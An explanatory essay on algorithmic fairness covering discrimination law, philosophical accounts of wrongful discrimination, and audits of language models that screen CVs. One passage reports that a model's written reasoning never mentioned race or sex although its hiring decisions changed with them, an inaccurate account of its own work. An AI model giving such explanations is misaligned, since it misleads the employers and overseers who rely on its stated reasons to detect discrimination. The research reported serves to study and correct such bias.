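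The measure works well when nobody disputes the condition. If a company hires for two jobs, and more women apply for the one with fewer vacancies, conditioning on the job separates the effect of the selection rule from the effect of where women applied. The measure also does not use the outcome label, so a biased record of past performance cannot distort it as it does equalized odds.

### Replies to their argument

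The insurer's two results, 13.4 points and zero, show that the choice of condition can decide the outcome. Conditioning on career gaps removes the disparity that the court is supposed to examine. This condition makes sense only if the insurer is justified in using career gaps, which is the legal question at issue. Wachter and colleagues recognise that choosing a condition is a legal and political judgment that the measure cannot replace. A company could still choose the condition that gives the lowest figure, so a court would want to see the unconditional figure beside it.

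The measure also depends on the size of the group. If the insurer had 1,000 male applicants and only 100 female ones, and invited 40% and 28% of them as before, women would make up 10.7% of the rejected and 6.5% of the invited. The disparity would fall from 13.4 points to 4.2, although each woman's chance of an interview would be the same. Averaging can also hide disparities, because an office that rejects too many women can cancel out one that rejects too many men. Publishing the selection rates for each group and condition would avoid both problems.

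In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that some algorithmic discrimination is direct, for example when a model uses a proxy that is inseparable from a protected ground, or when it reproduces the prejudice of the people whose decisions it learned from. Most writers, including Wachter and colleagues, assume that algorithms discriminate indirectly. The distinction matters because a business reason usually cannot justify direct discrimination, but a measure of disparity does not show which kind has occurred.

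Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues (2023) agree that the law is not a decision tree, but they think technical work can help by making explicit the assumptions a court would have to examine. This seems the better use of fairness statistics under both US and EU law. A developer cannot wait for a judgment before choosing a model, and a company that has calculated several measures, compared alternatives and recorded its reasons can answer more of a judge's questions than one that has calculated nothing.

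### Bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to look for such problems before anyone sues. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, must examine their data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used.

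The Act does not define bias, name a fairness criterion or limit the size of any gap between groups. In some respects, it treats bias as broader than discrimination. A medical system that works badly for people with a rare blood type could have a bias that affects health, although blood type is not a protected ground. There can also be bias before anyone has suffered a disadvantage. But the Article 10 duty concerns data and falls on the provider, and whether a decision discriminates also depends on how the employer uses the system, where it sets the threshold and why.

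A provider can therefore violate Article 10 when no discrimination has occurred, or comply with it and sell a model that an employer then uses in a discriminatory way. The Act leaves existing non-discrimination law in force. It helps claimants mainly by making evidence available, because national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can demand the documentation that providers must keep. If the insurer's supplier had examined its data properly, that documentation might show that it knew about the effect of career gaps.

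### Legal elements and fairness criteria

The table lists what a court may need to decide in the insurer's case and how much a fairness criterion or similar measurement would help.

| Legal element | What a measurement can supply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protected ground (US and EU) | Selection rates for each value of a sensitive attribute | Whether the attribute stands for a ground that the law protects |
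| Comparison group (US and EU) | The gap between any two groups, with or without conditions | Which applicants to compare and which conditions are legitimate |
| Disparity (US) or particular disadvantage (EU) | The size of the gap and whether chance could explain it | How large or lasting the gap must be |
| Causation (mainly US) | The change in the gap when the developer removes a feature | Whether the tool scored the claimants, and which part of the process counts as one practice |
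| Business necessity (US) or legitimate aim and proportionality (EU) | How well a feature predicts the recorded outcome | Whether the records are sound, and whether the aim is important enough to justify the disadvantage |
| Alternative practice (US) or necessity of the means (EU) | The gap and the accuracy of each model that the developer has tried | How much accuracy or money the employer must give up |
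| Disparate treatment (US) or direct discrimination (EU) | Whether the decision changes when only the sensitive attribute changes | Whether a proxy is inseparable from the protected ground, and why the employer chose or changed the model |
| Lawful correction (US and EU) | The thresholds or weights that would close the gap | Whether the employer may use them |

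## A coin-toss example and philosophical accounts of wrongful discrimination

Courts in the United States and the EU examine the cause of a gap between groups and whether it is justified. Philosophers have asked a more basic question: are unequal error rates unfair at all? Brian Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that they need not be. He uses an example with coins so that no one would attribute the unequal error rates to prejudice.

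### People, coins and rooms

Each person in the example receives a weighted coin at random and then goes, also at random, into one of two rooms. Each coin has a label with its exact probability of landing heads, which is never 0.5.

An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and the label is not a proxy for the room, since people were assigned to rooms at random. No other method can be expected to predict better.

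Hedden puts 20 people in each room and assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels predict.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Predicted heads, landed heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted heads, landed tails | 3 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed heads | 1 | 4 |
| Predicted tails, landed tails | 7 | 6 |

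Ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. Nearly every other statistic differs.

| Statistic | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of positive decisions | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions of tails, as a share of all predictions of tails | 12.5% | 40% |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |
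| Average score of people whose coin landed heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin landed tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven proposed criteria, and the algorithm violates ten of them. The two missing from the table are the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (3 in room 1 and 1 in room 2) and the ratio of predicted heads to actual heads (1.2 and 1). Amsterdam's statistic, the false positive share, is not among the eleven, but it also differs between the rooms (15% and 20%).

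The algorithm applies the same threshold to everyone but makes more mistakes in room 2, where outcomes are harder to predict. Most coins in room 1 are clear cases, while every coin in room 2 has a chance of heads close to 0.5. Differing base rates, which made the criteria conflict in Amsterdam, cannot explain the difference between the rooms.

It satisfies only the calibration criterion, because each label gives a coin's true probability in either room. This holds only if the algorithm reports scores. If it reported only "heads" or "tails", its predictions of heads would be right 75% of the time in room 1 and 60% in room 2.

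### What the example proves

Hedden concludes that no statistical criterion, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a predictive algorithm to be fair. A single fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary.

Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, not to the decisions people make with them, and only to unfairness to individuals because of their group. He does not claim that a calibrated algorithm must be fair, since it might still use group membership or a proxy for it. He also accepts that violating the other criteria can be evidence that something is wrong.

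The argument also applies to cases that do not involve chance in the way coin tosses do. Hedden asks readers to imagine real people and an algorithm whose scores match their true probability of, for example, defaulting on a loan. Past injustice may have affected who has a low income. If someone sorts these people into two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

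Hedden compares algorithms to road pricing. A fee for driving at rush hour reduces traffic but costs poor drivers a larger share of their income. He thinks it is better to charge everyone and cut taxes for low earners than to exempt poor drivers, which would bring back some of the traffic. Likewise, it may be better to leave an accurate algorithm alone and change the decision thresholds or the social conditions behind the data. He concedes that a developer usually can't change taxes, and that there is sometimes good reason to modify an algorithm that is itself fair.

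### Replies about groups and evidence

The most obvious objection is that rooms are not like races. Hedden agrees that nobody has oppressed the people in a room and that the room does not affect how a coin lands, but he replies that one counterexample is enough. That is correct, but the counterexample refutes only a claim about groups of every kind. Someone could still hold that certain gaps between groups with a history of injustice are unfair.

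According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone defend a view of this type, on which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could make it more accurate for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Grant describes what he calls evidentiary unfairness, which arises because disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood, for example, has trouble proving that she is reliable. Hedden could answer that the injustice lies in society or in the lending decision. The disagreement would then be partly about what to call unfair, since both sides accept that a developer may have reason to act.

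In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection. One could find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a tool like COMPAS estimates the risk from what similar defendants did. They compare an insurer that sets a driver's premium from the driver's own record with one that uses the accidents of other people of the same age and sex. They argue that the second practice needs a special justification because it does not treat the driver as an individual. They claim only that Hedden has not ruled out equal error rates as part of that justification.

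Their distinction matters because most machine learning uses other people's data. But Hedden's example with real borrowers seems to answer it. An algorithm trained on other people's records could produce those scores, and people sorted into rooms at random still couldn't complain about their room. If judging people by the behaviour of others is objectionable, it is equally objectionable in both rooms.

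In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman (2020) separates what one should believe from what one should do. In her example, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. That is enough to hold John liable in a civil case but not to convict him of a crime, because a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake. Similarly, a score that is equally reliable for two groups helps its user decide what to believe about a person. Fairness usually concerns how to treat people, which also depends on how bad each kind of error is.

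Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If this ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may consider mistakes about one group worse than mistakes about the other, or the data may be biased. Hellman regards such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. In Hedden's rooms the ratios of the error rates are 3 and 1, so her test would wrongly suggest unfairness there. This does not refute her, because evidence that misleads in one case can still be useful in general.

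### Replies about calibration

Other critics dispute calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. He finds it plausible because a score should be equally strong evidence whatever group a person belongs to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu replied in 2025 that everyone belongs to many groups. A score calibrated for men and for women may be wrong on average for older women, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not normally regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

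Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines coins without labels, where we know only that every coin in one room has a probability of 0.1 and every coin in the other 0.3. The only calibrated method is to score people by their room. If he had to give up either calibration or blindness to the group, Hedden would give up blindness. Many laws would require blindness instead if the rooms were races.

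In 2022, Benjamin Eva proposed a new criterion that requires each group's average score to match its base rate. The coin algorithm passes, since both are 0.5 in each room. Eva finds it unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when they are not. The encyclopedia's entry gives airport screening as a counterexample, since airports screen everyone's bags and many people see that as fair precisely because it ignores differences in risk. In 2023, Beigang suggested comparing error rates only between people who are alike in everything except their group. The coin algorithm would pass this test too, because people with identical coins get identical predictions. Applying the test to race requires deciding which other characteristics can be separated from race, the question on which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann disagree with the causal modellers.

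There is still no agreement. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion after all, as long as we keep it separate from questions of distributive justice.

### One lender and five accounts of what makes discrimination wrong

Hedden relies on readers agreeing that the coin algorithm is fair. Most probably will, but lenders and employers face harder cases, and judging those requires some account of what makes discrimination wrong.

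Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, savings and past payments. Its records are accurate and it does not use group membership. Suppose also that someone knows which applicants would repay, including those it rejects. (The figures are invented.)

| | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 665 | 380 |
| Would repay, rejected | 135 | 220 |
| Would default, approved | 35 | 20 |
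| Would default, rejected | 165 | 380 |

In both groups, 95% of approved applicants repay. But the lender rejects 37% of the reliable applicants in the poorer group and 17% of those in the richer group. The eight numbers give the whole joint distribution of group (A), outcome (Y) and decision (D), so any statistic based only on these variables can be calculated from them.

In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) describes three main kinds of account, based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations. He has defended a harm-based account that gives more weight to harming people who are already badly off. Applying it to the lender requires knowing how much each rejection harms the applicant, but the table counts all rejections equally. A richer applicant may borrow from relatives, while a poorer one may have to pay 40% interest elsewhere. Some of the 380 people who would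 have defaulted may be better off without the loan.

Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, also bases his account on harm and shows why no single error rate can measure it. Any wrong diagnosis is bad for a patient, so patients want an accurate model. A prisoner seeking parole is worse off with a high risk score even if it is correct, and benefits from a mistakenly low one. Thomsen adds that a model with worse results for a minority does not cause harm in this way if nobody could have improved those results. Assessing harm therefore also requires knowing what other models were possible.

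The main difficulty for harm-based accounts is discrimination that seems to harm nobody. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a man fires a female employee because he dislikes women. He convincingly blames her performance, nobody ever learns his motive, and she finds a better-paid job. Many people would still say he wronged her. A defender of the harm account can reply that the act shows only his bad character, or that losing the first job was a harm even though she found a better-paid one.

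Benjamin Eidelson (2015) can explain the case more directly. He argues that discrimination is wrong in itself when it shows disrespect for someone as a person, for example by giving her interests less weight because she is a woman. If two lenders produced the same table, one after seriously considering the applicants' interests and the other because its managers wanted to keep the poorer group away, only the second would be disrespectful. Critics object that motives affect how much we blame someone, not whether the act was permissible. For example, saving a drowning stranger is permissible even if the rescuer does it in the hope of a reward.

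In a 2008 book, Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, which means that someone with power over them treats them as inferior in a way that others can recognise. It can be wrong without a bad motive or a harmful result. What an act expresses depends on its history and on social conventions, so one can't find it in a dataset. Critics doubt that what an act expresses matters by itself, because a tourist who unknowingly uses an insulting foreign word and hurts nobody does not seem to have done anything wrong.

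Asking every applicant for their income probably demeans nobody. Hellman later proposed that such neutral rules can wrong people in a separate way, by compounding injustice. If the poorer group earns less because employers excluded its members' parents from good jobs, a lender that rejects them for low income adds to that injustice. If the group earns less because most of its members are recent graduates, there may be no injustice to compound.

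Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can keep a group subordinate, with less power and respect than others. It can deny people deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices about their lives without always having to think of their race or sex as a disadvantage. And it can deny them a basic good, something they need to be, and be seen as, equal members of society. Whether a loan is a basic good depends on the society and what the loan is for. Sangiovanni objects in *Discrimination, Pluralism, and Social Subordination* that deliberative freedom is not a separate reason against discrimination.

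The idea of equal opportunity comes closest to a statistic. Hardt and colleagues named one of their criteria after it, and the lender violates that criterion because reliable applicants have a 63% chance of a loan in one group and 83% in the other. But the criterion takes Y as given. A more demanding idea of equal opportunity also requires that both groups had a fair chance to become reliable borrowers. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, tries to connect such arguments to the statistical criteria.

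Opportunities can also be unequal without anyone selecting people by group. The encyclopedia's entry on algorithmic fairness describes an advertisement for technical careers that more men than women saw, although the advertiser had not targeted either group. Lambrecht and Tucker, who found this, suggest that other companies had outbid the advertiser for women's attention.

### Where the accounts agree and disagree

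The next table adds facts about the lender one at a time. None of them changes any of the eight numbers.

| Added fact | Why it could matter |
|---|---|
| Rejected applicants can borrow only at very high interest | The harm is greater. If the loan is a basic good, Moreau's account applies too. |
| Managers chose the income rule to keep the poorer group away | Eidelson would call this disrespect. |
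| Past discrimination lowered the group's incomes | The lender compounds an injustice, and opportunities were unequal from the start. |
| Rent records would identify many of the 220 reliable applicants, at almost no cost | The harm and the loss of opportunity are avoidable. Ignoring the records may show too little concern for the applicants. |

If all four facts are true, every account gives some reason to object to the lender. If the managers are hostile but a bank next door offers the same loan, disrespect may be the only objection. If the managers are conscientious but the rejected applicants fall into expensive debt, the lender harms them without showing disrespect.

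Eidelson and Moreau disagree about lenders who intend no harm. Eidelson doubts that a neutral rule with unequal effects is discrimination in the same sense as a hostile one, though he thinks the law may restrict such rules in order to open opportunities to disadvantaged groups. Moreau sees such rules as a form of negligence when their maker gives too little thought to the people they disadvantage. Choosing between the two accounts requires knowing how the lender reached its decision and having a view on what lenders owe applicants.

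### Which groups count

Philosophers also disagree about which characteristics can be the basis of discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen limits it to socially salient groups, where membership affects how people treat each other in many areas of life. Race, sex and religion qualify, but eye colour does not. Others include only groups that society has put at a disadvantage. On the least restrictive view, any characteristic qualifies, even having been born in a hospital painted pink.

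Each view has awkward consequences. A manager who hires only relatives, or chooses applicants by tossing a coin, acts arbitrarily, but few people would call that discrimination against non-relatives or people who lost the toss. A rule about disadvantaged groups might cover people of low intelligence, so that a university would discriminate by selecting students by ability. It would also mean that nobody can discriminate against men or white people as such, which many find hard to accept. On the social salience view, men and white people can be victims of discrimination.

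These disagreements affect how much the coin example proves. The two rooms are neither salient nor disadvantaged, so on two of the three views they are not the kind of group that can be discriminated against. Someone who holds either view would expect to find no discrimination by room, whatever the algorithm's error rates.

Room, race and hospital colour can each serve as the attribute A in a dataset. Parity criteria also do not depend on which group is oppressed, as Kong objected. This fits the social salience view, provided someone has already chosen a salient attribute, but it does not fit the view that only disadvantaged groups count.

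### The levelling-down objection

A developer can make two groups equal by improving results for one or by worsening them for the other. Derek Parfit used the second possibility to argue against philosophers who value equality in itself. If everyone became equal in sight because sighted people went blind, it would be hard to find anything good in the result.

Thomsen applies this to medical tests. Suppose a model correctly classifies tumours as benign or malignant for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve its accuracy for the minority. With 10,000 patients in each group, it makes 100 mistakes in the majority and 500 in the minority. The hospital could achieve equal accuracy only by misdiagnosing 400 more majority patients, which would not benefit any minority patient.

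Demographic parity can have the same effect even when the model is perfect. Suppose 50% of tumours in majority patients and 20% of tumours in minority patients are malignant. A perfect model would select 500 of every 1,000 majority patients for treatment, and 200 of every 1,000 minority patients. To equalise these numbers, doctors would have to leave some cancers untreated, treat some patients who don't have cancer, or both.

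With the labels in room 2, the algorithm can't make fewer than eight errors on average. To match that room's false positive and false negative rates in room 1, it could predict heads for a random 63% of the 0.75 coins and a random 30% of the 0.125 coins. Errors in room 1 would then rise from four to eight, without benefiting anyone in room 2.

This problem also arises in practice. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that developers often achieve parity by levelling down and seldom justify it. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting worked partly by levelling down.

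Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin reply that equality is only one value among several. On this view, levelling down makes the outcome better in one respect, because it is more equal, but usually worse overall, so an egalitarian can oppose the extra 400 misdiagnoses. Some critics deny that levelling down is better even in one respect, and Campbell Brown has challenged them to explain what "better in a respect" means.

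Thomsen answers that this reply does not defend the parity criteria, even if it defends egalitarianism. Egalitarians care about how good people's lives are as a whole, which is not the same as their share of correct diagnoses. If the patients with 99% accuracy were the poorer group, equal accuracy would require making them even worse off. An egalitarian would have reason to object to that, but the criterion treats this case the same as one in which those patients were the richer group.

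The objection is strong against parity as a goal in itself, but it does not apply in the same way when the number of places is fixed. If a university admits 100 students and replaces one applicant with another, somebody gains. The objection also does not excuse a gap that the hospital could have reduced with better data. A developer can also rule out levelling down explicitly. Baumann describes adding a baseline for each group to a requirement of equal benefits, so that equality cannot come at the better-off group's expense. In the tumour example, the gap would then remain at four points until someone found a way to help the minority.

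### Using a statistic without a complete theory

A regulator can examine error rates without first deciding between Eidelson's and Moreau's accounts of wrongful discrimination. Hedden and Hellman both accept that a gap in error rates between groups can be evidence of unfairness, and people who disagree about what unfairness is can still use that evidence.

Suppose there are 100 lending models, and 20 of them wrong some applicants by the standards of most of the accounts. Large gaps in error rates appear in 16 of these 20 and in 24 of the other 80. If the regulator finds a large gap in a model's error rates, the chance that the model wrongs applicants rises from 20% to 16 ÷ 40 = 40%. If there is no such gap, the chance falls to 4 ÷ 60, or about 7%. With limited staff, the regulator should investigate the models with large gaps first.

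This works only if someone has already identified wrongful models by other means, because otherwise nobody could know how often wrongful models have gaps. Identifying them requires some agreement about clear cases, but not a complete theory. The regulator must also have measured gaps between groups that matter. The figures must come from similar models and populations, since, as Hedden notes, the strength of the evidence depends on the base rates and on how many people in each group are borderline cases.

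De-biasing can destroy the evidence of wrongful discrimination. If all 100 developers adjust their models until the gaps disappear, the regulator will no longer be able to tell the models apart. Some adjustments will also remove the wrong, for example when it consisted of harmful rejections that no longer occur. But a lender that chose its rule to keep a group away, or ignored records that would have helped reliable applicants, may now have a model with equal error rates without having corrected that wrong.

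## Language models that screen applicants and answer questions about groups

A regulator can compare a lender's error rates across groups because the lender's records list each person's group, or because someone can add it. An employer who gives CVs to a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, usually has no such record. The model reads the whole CV and may infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity from a name, a pronoun, membership of a society for Black engineers or a way of writing. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English. Removing names therefore does not remove every sign of an applicant's group. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that human employers also infer gender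 from other signals in a CV.

The employer also has fewer ways to correct the model. Another company trained it, so the employer cannot reweight the training data or add a constraint during training, and setting a separate threshold for each group would require knowing each applicant's group. The employer is mostly limited to changing the wording of the instructions. The same model is also used to write history essays and answer legal questions, and a rule that suits hiring may not suit those tasks.

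### Changing the name on a CV

Researchers usually test these models by changing the name on a CV and keeping the rest the same. Jiafu An and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, using about 361,000 fictitious CVs. They randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and gave each CV a name that suggests a race and a sex. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the CVs from 0 to 100. The researchers' summary on VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), gives the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

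| | Points compared with equally qualified white men |
|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 |
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

A Black name lowered a man's score by 0.30 points but raised a woman's by 0.16. If half the applicants of each race are women, comparing scores by race alone would show a gap of only 0.07 points, about a quarter of the gap between Black and white men. All five models favoured women, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

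Differences this small matter only near a cut-off. If employers advance everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, An and colleagues estimate that Black men's chances fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's rise by 1.7. If 35% of white men pass, then 33.6% of Black men and 36.7% of Black women do. The impact ratio between Black men and Black women is 33.6 ÷ 36.7 = 0.92, so a New York City bias audit would probably not show a ratio below four-fifths. But if many employers use the same model, the same people face a small disadvantage each time they apply.

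### Adding a real company to the prompt

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, including a reminder of discrimination law, on real CVs with changed names. With a bare prompt, the instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

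Gaps between groups reached 12 percentage points and always favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. When the prompt included text about Meta and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of applicants. The gap was about as large without Meta's statements about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which Karvonen and Marks had suspected of causing it.

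The models' explanations did not show that race or sex had affected their decisions. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Some companies publish the internal parameters of their models, so researchers can change how these models process a text. As it reads, a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks used these steps in every layer of the model:

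1. Average the activations over texts that signal one race, and separately over texts that signal the other.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, rescaled, as the race direction u.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two averages along that direction.
4. For every new CV, move the activations v to the midpoint.

The last step is:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the position of v along the race direction. If the two averages are at 4 and −2, the midpoint is 1, and the method moves every CV to 1, wherever it started. It does the same for sex.

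The remaining gaps were below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Some CVs indicated race only through an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, so deleting names would not have hidden it. The edit worked on these CVs too, although the researchers had calculated the direction from other texts.

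This method reintroduces the sensitive attribute as a direction, which someone has to calculate from texts labelled by group. Karvonen and Marks used two races and two sexes and did not test combinations, so it is unclear whether removing both directions would also remove a penalty that falls only on Black men, like the one An and colleagues found. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet normally can't make this edit.

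### Why the studies disagree

Karvonen and Marks found a bias in the opposite direction from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. Wilson and Caliskan used embedding models, which turn each document into a list of numbers, so that a computer can rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. According to HR Dive, these models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and women's names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. (These percentages count how often a group came out ahead, so they do not give the size of the gap.)

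The age of the model also matters. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each model, they made 24,024 pairs of applications to real job adverts. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model decided whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, invited only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Its invitation rate was therefore 2.1 percentage points higher for white applicants (510 ÷ 24,024), slightly more than the 1.6-point difference in a field experiment with large American employers.

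Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from the later stages of training, in which companies adjust a model's behaviour, but they did not test this.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models hired women more often and rated them as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. Keita and colleagues also found a pay gap. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Estimates for the men's versions were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average, but the wording also differed, for example "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers used the same wording for both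 sexes on 300 CVs, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

| Study | Task | Race favoured | Sex favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Depends on sex | Women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview decision with company details | Black | Women |
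| Wilson and Caliskan | Ranking by similarity to the job | White | Men |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Phone interview, yes or no | White | Men |
| Gao and colleagues, newer models | Phone interview, yes or no | Black or neither | Women or neither |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | No consistent pattern | Men |

The choice of model cannot explain all of this. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score, but men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other studies that used the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive race and gender bias, and the other found none but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. An employer therefore learns little from a published audit unless the auditors tested the version of the model that the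 employer uses, on the same task and with a similar prompt.

A finding of no bias also needs checking, because a model that ignores the CV altogether would pass any test that changes only the name. Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms and found that some of those that appeared unbiased could not properly evaluate a CV.

### What a name stands for

Keita and colleagues point out that a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex, so a model's reaction to a distinctively Black name may partly be a reaction to social class. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a recent audit of recruitment models, used only two names per group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the group from the effect of those particular names. Many Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name, and these tests provide little evidence of how a model treats them.

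Some ethnic groups are hard to signal in an application. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the applicant's ethnic group from the full application, including the name and memberships. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% for Native American versions and 8% for white ones. In most of the other cases, they answered that they could not tell. For these models, the "white" CV was closer to a CV with no stated ethnicity, so comparing other CVs with it may partly measure the effect of mentioning ethnicity.

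These tests, like the same experiment with human employers, can reveal direct discrimination but not disparate impact, so the insurer that marked down career gaps would pass them.

### Questions where equal treatment is wrong

The CV tests count every difference between groups as a fault, which is a sensible starting point in hiring. But people also ask language models questions whose right answer depends on the group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. They call the ability to recognise meaningful differences between groups "difference awareness" and wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to measure it.

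Their first kind of question is descriptive, meaning it is about facts. In one example, a clothes shop forbids employees to wear anything on their heads, and the model must decide which the shop may forbid an applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion, so the correct answer is the cap, and a model that treats the two alike is wrong about the law.

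Normative questions depend on values as well as facts. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two such questions from the benchmark, both about whether there should be an effort to increase the number of Black or white Americans in an occupation.

| Occupation | Correct answer in the benchmark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sewing machine operators | Neither group | The occupation is relatively balanced |
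| University and college teachers | Black Americans | Black Americans are under-represented |

Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer "neither" both times, even if they accept the employment figures. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and let users choose which of the eight question sets fit their values.

Correlation-based tests record what a model associates with a group, for example by comparing how it completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". These tests do not specify whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it ought to be. Wang and colleagues consider them useful for finding possible problems, but wrote no questions of this kind.

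Half of the questions in each set require a distinction between groups, and half require equal treatment. The benchmark has two scores:

DiffAware = A ÷ 1,000

CtxtAware = A ÷ (A + W)

A is the number of correct answers to the 1,000 questions that require a distinction. W is the number of the other 1,000 questions on which the model wrongly drew a distinction. A model that always answers "both the same" gets half of all questions right but has a DiffAware score of zero. A model with 400 correct distinctions and 200 wrong ones has a DiffAware score of 0.40 and a CtxtAware score of 0.67.

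Wang and colleagues tested ten models. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored nearly perfectly on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new measures. Instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered scores on DiffAware, one of the new measures. One model had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation, but after such an instruction it answered that neither sex was.

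### What an instruction to be unbiased changes

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. In one test, they let it answer, then asked again with the instruction "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". In another, they asked it to decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. Their published scores for the occupation questions imply the following accuracy.

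| Correct answers | Question alone | Told to be unbiased | Told to decide first whether the group matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that require a distinction | 77% | 5% | 90% |
| Questions that require equal treatment | 44% | 100% | 14% |
| All questions | 60% | 52% | 52% |

Each instruction changed how often the model distinguished between groups, but neither made it better at telling the two kinds of question apart. On two of the other three question sets, however, the two-step method raised the model's overall accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points. The instruction to be unbiased did not always reduce difference awareness, and it raised GLM-5.1's DiffAware score on questions about offensive phrases from 13% to 51%. The models had to answer with a single letter, so a model that writes out its reasoning first might do better.

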